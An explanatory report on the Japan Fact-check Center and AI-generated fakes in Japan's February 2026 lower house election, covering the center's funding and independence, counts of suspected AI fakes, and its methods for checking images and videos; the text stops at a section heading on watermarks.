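# The Japan Fact-check Center and AI-generated fakes in Japan's February 2026 lower house election

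## The election and the fact-checking center

The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) is a non-profit newsroom that checks claims circulating on the Japanese internet and publishes the results for free. Its editor-in-chief is Daisuke Furuta. In early 2026, JFC covered the general election for the lower house, the more powerful chamber of Japan's parliament. It found far more AI-generated images and videos than it had during the July 2025 upper house election.

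Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a prompt or an example. An AI fake is an image or video that someone has made or altered with such software and that viewers can mistake for a real record. Many writers, including Furuta, call it a deepfake.

False information is called misinformation when people spread it by mistake and disinformation when they spread it to deceive. The same video can be both, since a man who fabricates a video of a candidate spreads disinformation, while a neighbour who believes it and forwards it spreads misinformation. Innocent sharing seems to be common. In a large survey that the research institute GLOCOM ran for the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC), people who had passed on false stories often said they found them interesting or important, according to JFC's activity report.

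A fact-check is a published test of a factual claim against evidence, with the sources shown and a verdict given. It doesn't cover opinions or predictions. JFC gives the example of someone who says that it is cloudy, that it looks like rain and that he should take an umbrella. A fact-checker can test only whether it is cloudy. JFC's verdicts run from "accurate" through "almost accurate", "baseless" and "inaccurate" to "false". Readers may misjudge "baseless", which means that the evidence is missing or too thin to verify the claim, a weaker verdict than saying that the claim is wrong.

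### Sixteen days

Late on 9 January 2026, Japanese media reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had been in office for less than three months, was considering an early election. She confirmed the plan on 19 January, saying that the people should decide whether she ought to be prime minister (Asia News Network, *Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to dissolve Lower House*, 2026). She dissolved the lower house on 23 January, the official campaign opened on 27 January, and Japan voted on 8 February.

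The lower house election of 8 February 2026 took place 16 days after the dissolution. This was the shortest interval since the Second World War, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Lower House Dissolved for Feb. 8 Election*. In 2021 the interval was 17 days, according to *ボーターズ* (2026), the magazine of the Association for Promoting Fair Elections. The lack of warning probably mattered more than the one-day difference. In the same magazine, the Jiji Press commentator Masamitsu Takahashi recalls that most people in politics had expected a dissolution in April at the earliest, after parliament had passed the budget. Parties, election offices and fact-checkers had about a month from the first rumour to the count.

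Critics complained that voters had too little time to study the parties' policies, Thairath Online reported. Fact-checkers were short of time too, because a false claim takes moments to write and much longer to refute. They have to notice the claim, judge whether it matters, look for its origin and write up the evidence, and by then it may have reached most of its audience.

Video makes this even slower. In an essay for *ボーターズ*, Furuta points out that checkers have established methods for written posts, whose reasoning and sources they can examine line by line. With short videos, they must transcribe a huge number of clips and pick out the suspicious ones before they can start verifying. The clips last less than a minute and tend to leave out data and context, so viewers keep little more than an impression. Recommendation software also shows those viewers more clips of the same kind. Furuta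 expects the nationwide local elections of 2027 to be worse, because local campaigns are shorter than national ones and will run across the country at the same time.

Early voters made up 46.5 percent of those who voted in the 8 February election, up from 37.5 percent at the previous lower house election, in October 2024. In 25 of the 47 prefectures, they made up about half. A fact-check that appeared on the last weekend of the campaign therefore came too late for many of the people it might have helped.

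Party alliances had also changed. Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had governed with the Japan Innovation Party since October 2025. For 26 years before that, it had relied on Komeito, a party based in the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai. Komeito now joined its old opponent, the Constitutional Democratic Party, in a new opposition party that NewsX called the Centrist Reform Alliance (Chudo for short in Japanese). Only the two parties' lower house members joined the new party; their upper house members stayed in the original parties. Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, both pictured in Associated Press' *Japan's Takaichi dissolves parliament after only 3 months in office* (2026), led the alliance into the election when it was only weeks old. The LDP won 316 of the 465 seats, while the alliance fell from 167 to 49.

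### Where the center came from

JFC grew out of a government decision not to legislate against false information. In a February 2020 report on online platforms, a study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications advised restraint in regulating false information by law and asked companies, academics and users to work on the problem together. The Safer Internet Association, a non-profit that internet companies had set up in 2013, took on the task. It already ran hotlines for illegal content and for victims of online abuse. In June 2020 it convened a forum of experts, who met ten times and in March 2022 recommended creating a fact-checking organisation, according to JFC's slides for the ministry (2023). JFC opened on 1 October 2022. In its launch announcement, *SIA、「日本ファクトチェックセンター」を設立* (2022), the association cited false stories about Covid-19 as an example of why Japan needed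 such a body.

Japan had fact-checkers before that, but they had few resources. The lawyer Hitofumi Yanai, then secretary-general of the FactCheck Initiative Japan, which supports such groups, wrote in *日本におけるファクトチェック活動の現状と課題* (2023) that the non-profit outlets struggled for money and had almost no full-time staff. He added that the newspapers and broadcasters that did some checking had no reporters to spare for it, and that Japan produced few fact-checks compared with South Korea and Taiwan. JFC started with a grant of 1.5 million dollars from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and 20 million yen from Yahoo Japan.

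Furuta took charge of the newsroom in September 2022, just before it opened. He had joined the Asahi Shimbun, a national daily, in 2002 and served as its Singapore bureau chief before leaving in 2015 to found BuzzFeed's Japanese edition. From 2020 to August 2022 he was a teaching fellow at Google News Lab, where he trained more than 20,000 journalists and students in digital reporting.

In its first months JFC published about ten articles a month. Health was the largest subject, and only two of the 40 articles JFC had published by the end of 2022 dealt with elections. By December 2024 it was publishing 30 to 40 fact-checks a month. In the slides *ファクトチェックの実践と課題*, Furuta now puts the figure at more than 40, including videos. The early count covered only articles, but output has still grown. Politics has taken up more of the work since 2024, and the 2026 election accounted for 25 fact-checks.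 JFC is still a small operation. In early 2025 it reported having two full-time staff, who worked with other editors and paid student interns.

In May 2023, according to its later slides for the ministry, JFC joined the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which was founded by the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. Three months earlier, according to Yanai, no Japanese organisation had the network's certification. Members must be non-partisan and fair, disclose their sources, funding and methods, and correct their mistakes openly. The network reviews organisations before certifying them, and readers who think JFC has broken the rules can complain to the network directly.

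### Who controls the newsroom

JFC is an internal body of the association, so its independence depends on rules. Under these rules, the newsroom alone decides what to check, how to check it, and what to publish. The association may not give the newsroom instructions and keeps JFC's money in a separate account.

Two committees oversee the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC). The steering committee, chaired by Masahiro Sogabe of Kyoto University, consists mainly of professors of law and media. It helped write the fact-checking guidelines, reviews articles and the choice of subjects after publication, and can recommend that the board of directors dismiss the editor-in-chief. In 2026 it also investigated an error that resulted from JFC's own use of AI. The audit committee is smaller and made up of legal experts. It checks whether the steering committee and the newsroom follow the rules and looks for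 conflicts of interest with the companies that fund JFC, according to *JFC活動報告*, JFC's activity report in Japanese.

The separation is not complete. JFC's secretary-general, Susumu Yoshida, is also the association's executive director, and association employees help the newsroom as a research team. LY Corporation, the successor to Yahoo Japan, is a member of the association, according to Japan Fact-check Center's *Structure of JFC*. LY also funds JFC, and its Yahoo! News service carries JFC's articles. Google and Meta, the other two big donors, do not appear on the membership list.

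### Money, and the charge of bias

JFC publishes its accounts, which leave no doubt about where the money comes from. Rounded to millions of yen, they read as follows.

| Fiscal year | Total income | Grants from internet companies | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (October to March) | 124.0 | 123.9 | 36.5 |
| 2023 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 70.1 |
| 2024 | 50.2 | 45.2 | 62.0 |

Google.org supplied 73.7 million yen in fiscal 2023, or 88 percent of JFC's income that year. The association's income from other sources was about a quarter of JFC's. Any financial pressure on the newsroom would therefore be much more likely to come from donors, especially Google, than from the association's ordinary members.

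Contributions to the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) have been shrinking. The Japan News' *Japanese fact-checking body for social media aims to counter fake news* (2022) reported that Yahoo Japan had promised 20 million yen a year, but in fiscal 2023 LY Corporation gave 5 million. In fiscal 2024 JFC spent nearly 12 million yen more than it took in and covered the gap with money it had carried over. It has been trying to earn more from teaching and selling its content, and grants fell to 90 percent of its income that year. JFC warns that it might have to stop work within months if a single platform withdrew, and cites the fact-checking center at Seoul National University, which suspended operations after a large platform ended its support.

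Yoichiro Tateiwa, the editor of the rival non-profit InFact, argued to a ministry panel in *ファクトチェックの持続可能性とは何か* (2024) that government funding gives fact-checkers a conflict of interest, because they examine what governments say. InFact lives on about 2 million yen a year in donations and pays its writers 10,000 yen an article, which gives some idea of how small a fact-checker's budget can be when it refuses large funders.

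Tateiwa did not extend the argument to internet companies, but it is fairly easy to do so. The false posts that JFC checks spread on services its donors own, including YouTube, so the newsroom might go easy on the companies' role. Furuta's own move from a Google fellowship to a newsroom that Google largely funds does nothing to ease that suspicion. JFC's precautions are the separate account, the published figures and the audit committee's check on sponsors. These are sensible, but they cannot show what an editor decides not to pursue. Furuta has also publicly called for binding rules on the same platforms, which is perhaps better evidence of independence, because one would not expect it from an editor who was protecting them.

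The complaint JFC hears most often is that its newsroom is politically biased and chooses what to check accordingly. Many of these critics reason that a former Asahi journalist must be hostile to the LDP, since the paper has a liberal reputation, while others call JFC the LDP's dog. Furuta replied in JFC's Japanese activity report that JFC had published more than 600 fact-checks by February 2025, including 151 about politics. By a wide margin, the largest group of these political checks refuted false claims about LDP politicians. He thinks that such claims multiplied after the popular Shinzo Abe left office, and that stories about the ruling party also draw more views. When JFC checks statements by politicians, it also checks the LDP most often, because it gives priority to the words of people in power.

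The count contradicts the idea that JFC only works against the LDP. It is harder to judge whether JFC selects claims fairly, since nobody has a list of the false claims it saw and did not check. JFC says it considers how many people a claim affects, how serious the consequences are and how close the matter is to people's lives in Japan, and all three criteria leave room for judgment. At its launch, JFC explicitly ruled out checking articles in general newspapers. The Japan News reported this without comment, naming its own parent paper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, among those exempt.

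## How many AI fakes were found, and what they showed

In a June 2026 essay for *ボーターズ*, four months after the vote, Furuta wrote that JFC and Japan's newspapers and broadcasters had published 96 fact-checks during the lower house campaign. In 16 of them, the checkers suspected that AI had produced the material, up from one for the upper house election of July 2025.

Concern was already widespread before election day, though no one had yet put these numbers to it. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026), an entry of 3 February in a database of AI incidents, reports that fact-checking organisations were warning people about fabricated street interviews. Software wrote the entry's summary, so it is a weak source for details. *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026), a Japan News editorial published on 6 February, two days before the vote, and reposted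 on QOSHE, reported a common belief that the situation was getting worse because generative AI let anyone make a fake video. Furuta's count is more useful than these impressions, but it should be interpreted with some care.

### Sixteen articles out of 96

The total matches one of Furuta's slides, which lists 25 fact-checks by JFC and 71 by other fact-checking organisations and major media. So about three quarters of the articles came from other newsrooms, each with its own way of choosing what to check. The total evidently leaves out six explainers that JFC also published.

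The 16 articles made up about 17 percent of the 96. The other 80 dealt with material that nobody suspected was made with AI. JFC's own election work included false claims about candidates and parties, unsupported allegations of election fraud and statements by the candidates themselves. People can write and spread falsehoods of that sort without using AI.

Furuta does not give the total number of fact-checks for the 2025 election, so the size of the increase in the AI share is uncertain. The single AI case that summer would have made up 2 percent of 48 fact-checks, or half a percent of 192. The share probably did rise, because it would have been as high as in 2026 only if newsrooms had published six fact-checks for the 2025 election. That is hard to believe when JFC alone had been publishing dozens a month.

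The single case from 2025 is a less reliable figure than the 16, because a few more cases would greatly change the comparison. Had there been five, the sixteenfold rise would be roughly threefold. Some AI material certainly circulated in 2025. The Nation's *2025 POLLS* (2025) reported that an upper house member of the Constitutional Democratic Party, who was seeking re-election, had complained about a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling the candidate's said things the candidate had never said. Such a complaint is counted only if a newsroom investigates it and publishes the result.

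In the same campaign, JFC debunked a video that supposedly showed the then prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, threatening a newscaster during a commercial break. Somebody had made it by editing real footage. This older way to fake a politician's behaviour requires a suitable recording, which generative AI does not need.

Furuta's figures also count articles, not individual fakes. Two newspapers may check the same video, and one article may cover several videos. The figures also do not measure what circulated, because newsrooms choose what to check. A bizarre AI video makes an attractive story, and editors who are worried about AI will look harder for examples. If more newsrooms were checking claims in 2026 than in 2025, that alone would have raised the number of articles.

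Other errors lower the count. Furuta writes that a blurred facial outline or an odd mouth movement used to reveal a fake, but that many current videos have convincing lighting, blinking and tone of voice. If he is right, checkers are missing some of the best fakes and will miss more as the software improves. It is hard to say whether these errors are larger than the ones that raise the count.

The 16 cases involved "suspected" AI use. Furuta does not claim that the checkers proved it in all of them, and for some videos proof may be impossible. The count is fairly good evidence that AI fakes went from a rarity to a regular part of fact-checkers' work in under seven months, but poor evidence of how many fakes were online or how many voters saw one.

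### What two companies found in 3.5 million items

Two companies tried to measure the circulating material directly. GMO Brand Security, which protects businesses from impersonation, collected social media posts from the campaign, and NABLAS helped analyse them with AI. They published the results in GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026). Nippon TV's news programme drew on the same data for a report on 13 February, according to GMO Brand Security's *Cooperation with Nippon TV's "news every."* (2026).

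The companies searched X, Facebook and TikTok for 1,391 election-related terms, such as the names of parties and candidates. Between 27 January and 7 February they gathered 3,518,661 items. This total includes reposts and quotations, so it is much larger than the number of different pictures and videos. The report describes the items inconsistently, as posts, images and videos in one place and as only images and videos in another.

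They then looked for signs of where the images and videos came from. One method was to read the metadata, the information that a camera or editing program writes into a file, such as the time, the device and the history of changes. This mostly failed because social media companies re-encode files on upload, which usually removes the metadata.

NABLAS's software looked for signs of AI generation, similarities to existing material, and inconsistencies between a picture and the text around it. It could find hints that someone had used AI, but the companies concluded that these do not show that a post is false, because people also use AI for honest purposes, and that a person still has to look at the context.

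The remaining option was to look for visible watermarks, which are logos or labels that anyone can see on the picture. The companies say these are the most accurate way now available to recognise AI material. More of the images and videos carried a watermark than expected, but many of the marks belonged to news organisations, production companies or individuals and had nothing to do with AI.

GMO and NABLAS detected no marked increase in posts with AI fakes during the campaign, but they found that the share of material marked as AI-generated rose to as much as 1.46 times its initial level. On X and Facebook, posts with AI-generated images or videos tended to spread more easily.

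The 1.46 figure is somewhat suspect. In the appendix, the companies explain that for each platform they searched for the two days between which the share had grown most. Almost any fluctuating figure will show growth if the days are chosen this way. The 1.46 seems to come from that search. If so, it is the largest rise they could find and is weak evidence of the general trend.

The reliance on visible marks is a bigger problem, because someone who wants viewers to believe a video is real has good reason to crop out the label or use software that does not add one. The method therefore works best on AI material whose makers are open about it, and it will tend to miss deliberate deception. Some of the material it finds may be satire that did not mislead anyone.

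The finding of "no marked increase" is compatible with Furuta's claim that AI fakes have become more common since the 2025 election. GMO and NABLAS looked only for a change within 12 days, and AI fakes could have been far more common than in 2025 throughout that period. The companies also left out YouTube, where several of the best-known fakes appeared. Their study is useful evidence against the idea that fakes increased steadily as the vote approached, but it did not test Furuta's comparison between elections.

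Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. GMO's business is to help customers show which messages come from them, and its report recommends that companies, news organisations and public figures use official badges more. NABLAS appears among the exhibitors in 総務省's *令和7年度 インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術の開発・実証事業 成果発信イベント* (2026), the programme of a government event on technology against false information. Such firms gain when customers believe that the problem is large and that their tools can solve it. Yet they reported no marked increase and conceded that outsiders cannot accurately identify AI fakes with current technology. Neither statement helps sales much, so both are easier to believe than the advice about badges, which fits GMO's business.

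### What the fakes showed

The fabricated street interviews attracted the most attention. They imitated television news segments in which a reporter asks passers-by for their opinions, and the invented passers-by spoke in support of a candidate. According to the OECD entry, they had an audience in the millions. Furuta's essay cites a JFC article on the campaign's AI fakes whose headline mentions elderly people fervently cheering for Takaichi.

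The format suits a forger well because a passer-by is hard to check. She has no name or known voice, and nobody expects to have seen her before, so a checker has to work from the video itself or the account that posted it. When a fake shows a politician, the checker can also compare it with the politician's diary, other recordings or the politician's own account.

The headline of JFC's article also mentions Chudo, the Centrist Reform Alliance, breaking into dance. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, drawing on The Japan Times, describes another fake that put two party leaders next to a red logo in a communist style. A picture like this is awkward to fact-check because it suggests that the leaders are communists or close to communism without making a claim about their policies that a checker could compare with the record.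 The checker can show that the picture is fabricated, but viewers may still associate the leaders with communism.

The Decoder also describes a YouTube channel, with nearly six million views, on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics. Not all of these views involved deception, because some viewers must have realised that the grandmothers did not exist and watched for fun. The same is true of clips of dancing politicians. A clip posted as a joke may become deceptive once somebody copies it without the original channel's name.

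In another case, a candidate posted real footage of a large crowd at his rally, but Grok, the chatbot built into X, identified it to users as AI-generated. The Decoder links this to the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when everybody knows that convincing fakes exist, because they can then dismiss real evidence as fabricated. Its example is Donald Trump, who claimed that authentic photographs of a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated. In the Japanese case, the error came from a chatbot rather than an opponent with a motive, but the candidate still had to prove that his crowd was real.

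A Toyo University professor surveyed voters about five false claims from the campaign, which *ボーターズ* lists in an article on teaching about elections. One was that AI had generated a video of the crowd at a Chudo street speech. Another was that a photograph of Takaichi's crowd really showed the New Year's Eve countdown in Shibuya, a busy district of Tokyo. The other three concerned foreigners and apartment prices, the budget of the government's agency for children, and a remark that Chudo's co-leader Tetsuo Saito had supposedly made. As the survey words them, none of the five depends on an AI-made picture, and the Chudo claim involves AI only because it wrongly calls a video AI-generated.

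In September 2026, seven months after the lower house election, JFC wrote that false images of speeches and fake posters now appear in almost every closely watched election. In August, before the election for governor of Okinawa, people shared an image in the style of a campaign poster that combined the face of the candidate Genta Koja with a slogan about creating an Okinawa that serves the national interest. People could have made such a poster years ago with ordinary image-editing software, but AI makes the work quicker and lets people without editing skills do it.

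### Fakes that praise

Most discussion of political deepfakes concerns attacks, such as a video in which a candidate appears to say something disgraceful. Furuta points out that the 2026 election also produced deepfakes supporting the prime minister. Supportive deepfakes can seem harmless because they damage nobody's reputation.

These fakes mislead voters about what other voters think. Someone who sees one pensioner after another praising Takaichi may conclude that many people of that age are turning to her, and may find it easier to do the same. The political scientist Masao Matsumoto, also writing in *ボーターズ*, thinks real enthusiasm spread this way during the election, with young people starting a trend and older people joining it. If he is right, there was something to gain from faking other voters' enthusiasm.

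The fabricated elderly supporters of Takaichi belong to the age group where her main opponents, the Chudo alliance, had most to lose. In Matsumoto's polling from the last days before the vote, 24 percent of respondents aged 70 or over intended to support a Chudo candidate in their local district, compared with 7 percent of those under 30. Older voters were by far the alliance's best age group, although the LDP still led among them with 34 percent. The choice of elderly supporters may be a coincidence, since lively old people are also popular on the internet.

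Flattering fakes are probably also harder to catch. A politician attacked in a fake has reason to complain, as the Constitutional Democrat did about the imitated voice in 2025, but one who benefits has little reason to report it. The invented pensioner cannot complain either. Fact-checkers have to find the video themselves or hear about it from a suspicious viewer.

Takaichi really was popular. Approval of her cabinet stood at around 70 percent soon after she took office and remained high. Taipei Times (2026) describes supporters who called their devotion "Sanakatsu", a play on a word for cheering on pop idols. Voters who saw a fake fan could easily have seen a real one the same day, so the fakes may have changed few people's picture of the race. This would not hold for a politician with little support, because fake fans could make a failing campaign appear to be gaining ground.

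### The surge on YouTube

The flattering fakes were a small part of a much larger increase in flattering videos. JFC published a separate analysis of YouTube after finding that videos favourable to the LDP had increased sharply. According to its headline, which Furuta's essay quotes, Takaichi's popularity raised the numbers, and short videos competed more on impressions than on policy. Furuta adds that most people who post such videos are anonymous, and that their clips increasingly create the "wind" in an election, the Japanese term for a swing in public mood.

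JFC's finding about YouTube should not be added to the 16 suspected AI cases, because a favourable video is not necessarily false or AI-made. A supporter can set ten seconds of a real speech to music, for example, without deceiving anyone. The finding matters here because it describes the kind of videos people were seeing when they came across the fakes. Viewers who had just watched several real clips of cheering crowds had little reason to question a fake one.

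The Asahi Shimbun counted about 90,000 election videos that users posted on YouTube during the campaign, according to Financial News' *YouTube Shorts Shook Up Japan's Election* (2026). The videos drew some 2.8 billion views, ten times as many as in the 2024 lower house election, and averaged about 31,000 views each.

| Videos | Reported views | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All election videos on YouTube | about 2.8 billion | Financial News |
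| Videos about Takaichi | 450 million | Financial News |
| Videos about the LDP | about 230 million | Financial News |
| Videos about the Centrist Reform Alliance | about 140 million | Financial News |
| The channel of AI grandmothers | nearly 6 million | The Decoder |

Even if every view of the grandmothers came during the campaign, the channel accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the total. But that is one channel, and nobody can calculate the combined share for all AI fakes without knowing which of the 90,000 videos were fake.

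A single official video drew far more views. The LDP uploaded a message from Takaichi on 26 January, and by 4 February it had more than 100 million views, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026). This was rare for a political video, and some people asked how much the party had spent on advertising, since promotion on X and other services seems to have produced part of the audience. View counts are a poor guide to popularity when a party can pay to raise them, and they also include repeat viewings by the same person.

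People who made AI videos of Takaichi's admirers had an existing audience, because interest in her had started well before the campaign. Taipei Times reports that the political website Senkyo.com found videos about her drew far more YouTube views from July to November 2025 than videos about any single party, with a jump when she became prime minister. According to Asia Business Daily's *YouTube Reshapes Japan's Election*, the Asahi figures show a clear shift from parties to personalities.

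The growth of election video also matters for Furuta's comparison. If people post and watch much more political video, the number of AI fakes can rise even when their share of the total stays the same. However, the tenfold increase cannot be used to correct Furuta's figures, because the Asahi compared 2026 with 2024 and he compared it with 2025.

### Who made them

Some of the makers were probably motivated by money. The Japan Times reported during the 2025 upper house campaign that some people who cut politicians' speeches into short clips wanted to help a party or candidate, while others wanted advertising revenue. These clips used real footage, so the report is only indirect evidence about AI fakes. But income depends on views in both cases, and people using AI don't have to find good footage. Business & Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026), which summarises a later article from the same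 newspaper, links the large amount of misleading election content to the ease of producing realistic images and videos.

Advertising would also explain why so much of the material favoured Takaichi. She was the most-watched politician in the country, so flattering her would have been a good way for someone with no political views to attract an audience. The videos of invented pensioners need not have been coordinated. Admirers or pranksters could also have made them, and their videos would look much the same to an outsider.

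By contrast, about 400 China-linked accounts used AI-generated images and coordinated posts against Takaichi, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026). If so, this was an influence operation, an organised and concealed attempt to shift public opinion. Software wrote this summary too, but other sources give it some support. Furuta notes that the Nikkei, Japan's main business daily, and other media reported a campaign against Takaichi by Chinese accounts, and says JFC has also observed such activity.

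JFC's article on the subject covers a wider dispute between Japan and China. China objected strongly to Takaichi's remarks about a possible crisis over Taiwan, and false information about both countries multiplied after she made them. JFC found altered videos that promoted "Ryukyu independence", the idea that Okinawa, once the Ryukyu Kingdom, should separate from Japan.

The figure of 400 is a poor measure of the accounts' importance because it doesn't show how many people saw their posts. The label "China-linked" also doesn't identify who ran them. The OECD entry nevertheless asserts that the campaign directly led to harm by manipulating public opinion. Furuta, more cautiously, infers from the LDP's landslide that the operation did not have the power to decide the election, though he regards organised interference from abroad as serious whether or not it succeeds. His inference is reasonable,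 but a campaign against Takaichi might still have reduced her party's vote without preventing a victory on that scale.

The weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun has accused Takaichi's camp of creating and spreading videos defaming her rivals in the 2025 LDP leadership race and opposition politicians in the 2026 election. The accusation does not depend on the use of AI. Takaichi denied it in parliament on 8 May, saying her staff had told her they had shared no negative information or videos about other candidates, according to Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals* (2026).

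## How the center checks a suspect image or video

Each fact-check by the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) presents the claim, the reason for checking it, the evidence and the verdict, in that order. Under the *JFC Fact-check Rules*, the newsroom must disclose its sources and steps as far as it can, so that readers can repeat the check, and should avoid anonymous sources. JFC used much the same method before the election, on a joke picture of a burning warehouse in November 2025, and after it, on a fake campaign poster in August 2026.

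### Finding claims

JFC's editors and paid student interns look for suspicious posts. Members of the public also send tips through a web form and JFC's account on the messaging app LINE, according to JFC's English activity report.

The staff use Meltwater, a commercial tool that searches social media, to find out how far a claim has spread. They enter keywords, and the tool returns the number of matching posts and where people posted them. After an earthquake in Kumamoto in July 2026, for example, an explosion at a shopping mall led to rumours of terrorism. JFC searched for combinations of words such as "Kumamoto", "Aeon Mall", "explosion" and "terrorism" and found about 9,900 posts in the week or so after the blast, nearly all of them on X. For another rumour about the explosion, it used Meltwater to add up the views, which came to at least 1.94 million.

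A keyword search finds only what people have typed, so it would miss an AI-made street interview captioned "This made me cry", where the political message is in the pictures and sound. The count can also include posts that reject the rumour, since these use the same words. Searches also miss much of the spread that happens offline. JFC reports that word of mouth was the most common way of passing on false stories in the GLOCOM survey it commissioned. Tips from the public partly make up for this, but they depend on somebody being suspicious enough to write in.

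### Choosing what to check

JFC finds more claims than it can check, so it prioritizes them by reach, seriousness and closeness. Its Japanese activity report gives an example of each: a matter that affects all of Tokyo comes before one that affects a single ward, a claim about Covid-19 before one about the common cold, and a claim about Japan before one about Britain.

In its articles, JFC justifies its choice to check a post by giving the number of reposts and views and a sample of replies. These numbers vary so much across its checks of suspect images that it evidently doesn't apply a fixed minimum.

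| Image or video | Reposts | Views | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Temu warehouse, November 2025 | over 4,300 | 11.23 million | Broken lettering |
| Altered army logo, May 2026 | over 180 | 150,000 | The original logo |
| News programme on shrine visits, May 2026 | 1,600 | over 1.11 million | Hidden watermark |
| Giant hail in India, May 2026 | over 1,200 | 3.97 million | Impossible movements |
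| G7 photograph without Takaichi, June 2026 | over 800 | over 1.23 million | The original photograph |
| Footballer "Ren Aoki", June 2026 | over 770 | over 1.1 million | No such player in the squad |

The replies help the staff judge whether a post is misleading anyone. The post with the Temu picture joked about the Chinese shopping site's low prices by claiming that the warehouse had burned down and the total damage was 7,000 yen. One commenter pointed out that the picture was obviously AI-made and carried the logo of Grok, X's chatbot. But others asked whether the fire was real, and JFC went ahead with the check. Reading the replies is a sensible but rough way to separate harmless satire from satire that people mistake for fact. People who reply are a small and untypical part of those who saw the post, and some of them may be joking too.

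JFC must also be fair between parties. IFCN's *The full text of the five key principles* (2025) requires certified fact-checkers to apply the same standard of evidence to equivalent claims and not to concentrate unduly on any one side. They must also consider how far a claim has spread and how important it is. These duties can conflict if most of the popular falsehoods in a campaign attack one party. A newsroom that prioritizes the most widely spread claims will then spend most of its time defending that party, and its critics will notice. The code addresses this conflict only with the word "unduly". It sets no quota, and a quota would be worse because it would make checkers look for minor falsehoods to balance the major ones.

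JFC's steering committee reviews articles only after publication. In a campaign of less than two weeks, it can therefore criticise a lopsided selection of claims but will rarely be able to correct it before the vote. Furuta treats selection as an open problem for any fact-checker. In slides on the difficulties public bodies would face, he asks who would choose the claims, who would answer critics, and whether this would amount to censorship.

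### Looking for the original

Once JFC has chosen an image or video to check, its staff usually try to find out where it came from by using reverse image search. They give a tool such as Google Lens the picture, or a still from the video, and get back copies and similar images with links to the pages where they appear.

Image search is most useful against old or foreign footage that has been relabeled, a kind of fake that requires no AI. In May 2026 a video on Threads supposedly showed second- and third-generation immigrants rioting in Paris. JFC used Google Lens to find videos from the same night, which showed football fans celebrating a Champions League victory. Another search showed that a supposed mosque being demolished in China was an amusement park in Indonesia.

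To find out whether somebody has altered a picture, the checker compares it with the original. In June 2026 a post on X mocked Takaichi for being left out of the group photograph at the G7 summit in France. The posted picture showed Trump, Macron and Zelensky without her, and some commenters believed it, but she appears in the original. In another case, the Chinese military's account on X criticised the new logo of a Japanese infantry regiment. The logo in the post did not match the one the regiment had published, so JFC concluded that someone had altered it.

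British checkers handled an election fake the same way two months after the Japanese vote. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) compares a picture showing the MP alongside Asian supporters to the photograph she posted on 12 April, in which the supporters appear to be white. Without the original, the checkers could not have shown exactly what had been changed. The edited version appeared within hours of her post.

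The earliest copy that a search finds may not be the original, because the search engine may not have recorded earlier ones. A checker can be more confident in a copy from a known photographer, a government or the person shown.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The picture may have been generated from scratch by AI, or it may be a real photograph that a voter took an hour ago and that search engines haven't indexed. *How to tell if an image is AI-generated*, a guide from the security company Malwarebytes, makes this point but adds that the lack of any earlier trace is suspicious if somebody says the picture has been circulating for days or shows a widely reported event. That helps with a supposed explosion in central Tokyo, but not much with an unknown pensioner praising the prime minister on an unknown street.

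### Looking for faults

Generative AI produces plausible pictures without working out how the objects in them behave, so it sometimes makes mistakes that could not appear in a real photo. On the burning Temu warehouse, part of the company's name read "TEHU", and a square sign had a pattern that did not form a logo. Lettering is a good place to look because a single wrong stroke is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong flame.

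Videos can also contain mistakes in the order of events. A 15-second clip from May 2026 showed lumps of ice, too big to hold in both arms, smashing cars and houses in India. JFC went through it almost second by second and found two mistakes that someone watching on a phone at normal speed would easily miss. Between seconds two and three, a roof collapses before the ice reaches it. Between seconds four and five, a lump that has landed on a white car slides into a narrow gap beside a building and vanishes.

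Furuta no longer expects this method to keep working. In his essay for *ボーターズ*, he describes watching supposed footage of air strikes on Iran and concluding, with some resignation, that people can no longer tell real from fake. The hail video suggests that he is slightly too pessimistic, since JFC caught it by eye only weeks before the essay appeared. But a careful forger will regenerate a clip until the roof breaks at the right moment, so an image or video without visible faults may still be fake.

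A checker can also mistake a real video for an AI-generated one. Phones and social media companies compress videos heavily, which can smear lettering and blur hands. It therefore matters whether a flaw shows something physically impossible or just poor image quality.

### Detection software

JFC also uses software that estimates whether AI made a picture. It checked the hail video with a detector from the company Hive, which rated the video as highly likely to be AI-generated. JFC also has a tool from the British company Logically for detecting fake videos, and reports back on how well the tool works in Japanese.

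These detectors learn from examples of real and fake images. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) trained its system, SYNTHETIQ VISION, on large numbers of them until it could recognise the small traces that AI generators leave. The institute reports more than 90 percent accuracy on its own test data. The system checks only faces, so it could not have helped with the burning warehouse.

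A detector that is 90 percent accurate can still flag more real clips than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 election clips, 50 of them fake, with a detector that is right nine times out of ten on both real and fake clips. It catches 45 of the fakes but also flags 95 of the 950 real clips, so about two thirds of the 140 flagged clips are real. That share falls if checkers use the detector only on clips they already have good reason to suspect, as JFC did with the hail. The detector may also be less accurate on clips from new generators, which leave traces it was not trained to recognize.

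Many people ask a chatbot whether an image is real. A journalist quoted by Mind Matters considers the vast majority of AI image detectors unreliable and says that Grok, which X users often consult about photographs, is frequently wrong. A chatbot's answer is also harder to assess than a detector's score, because it comes with fluent reasons whether or not it is right.

### Reading a watermark

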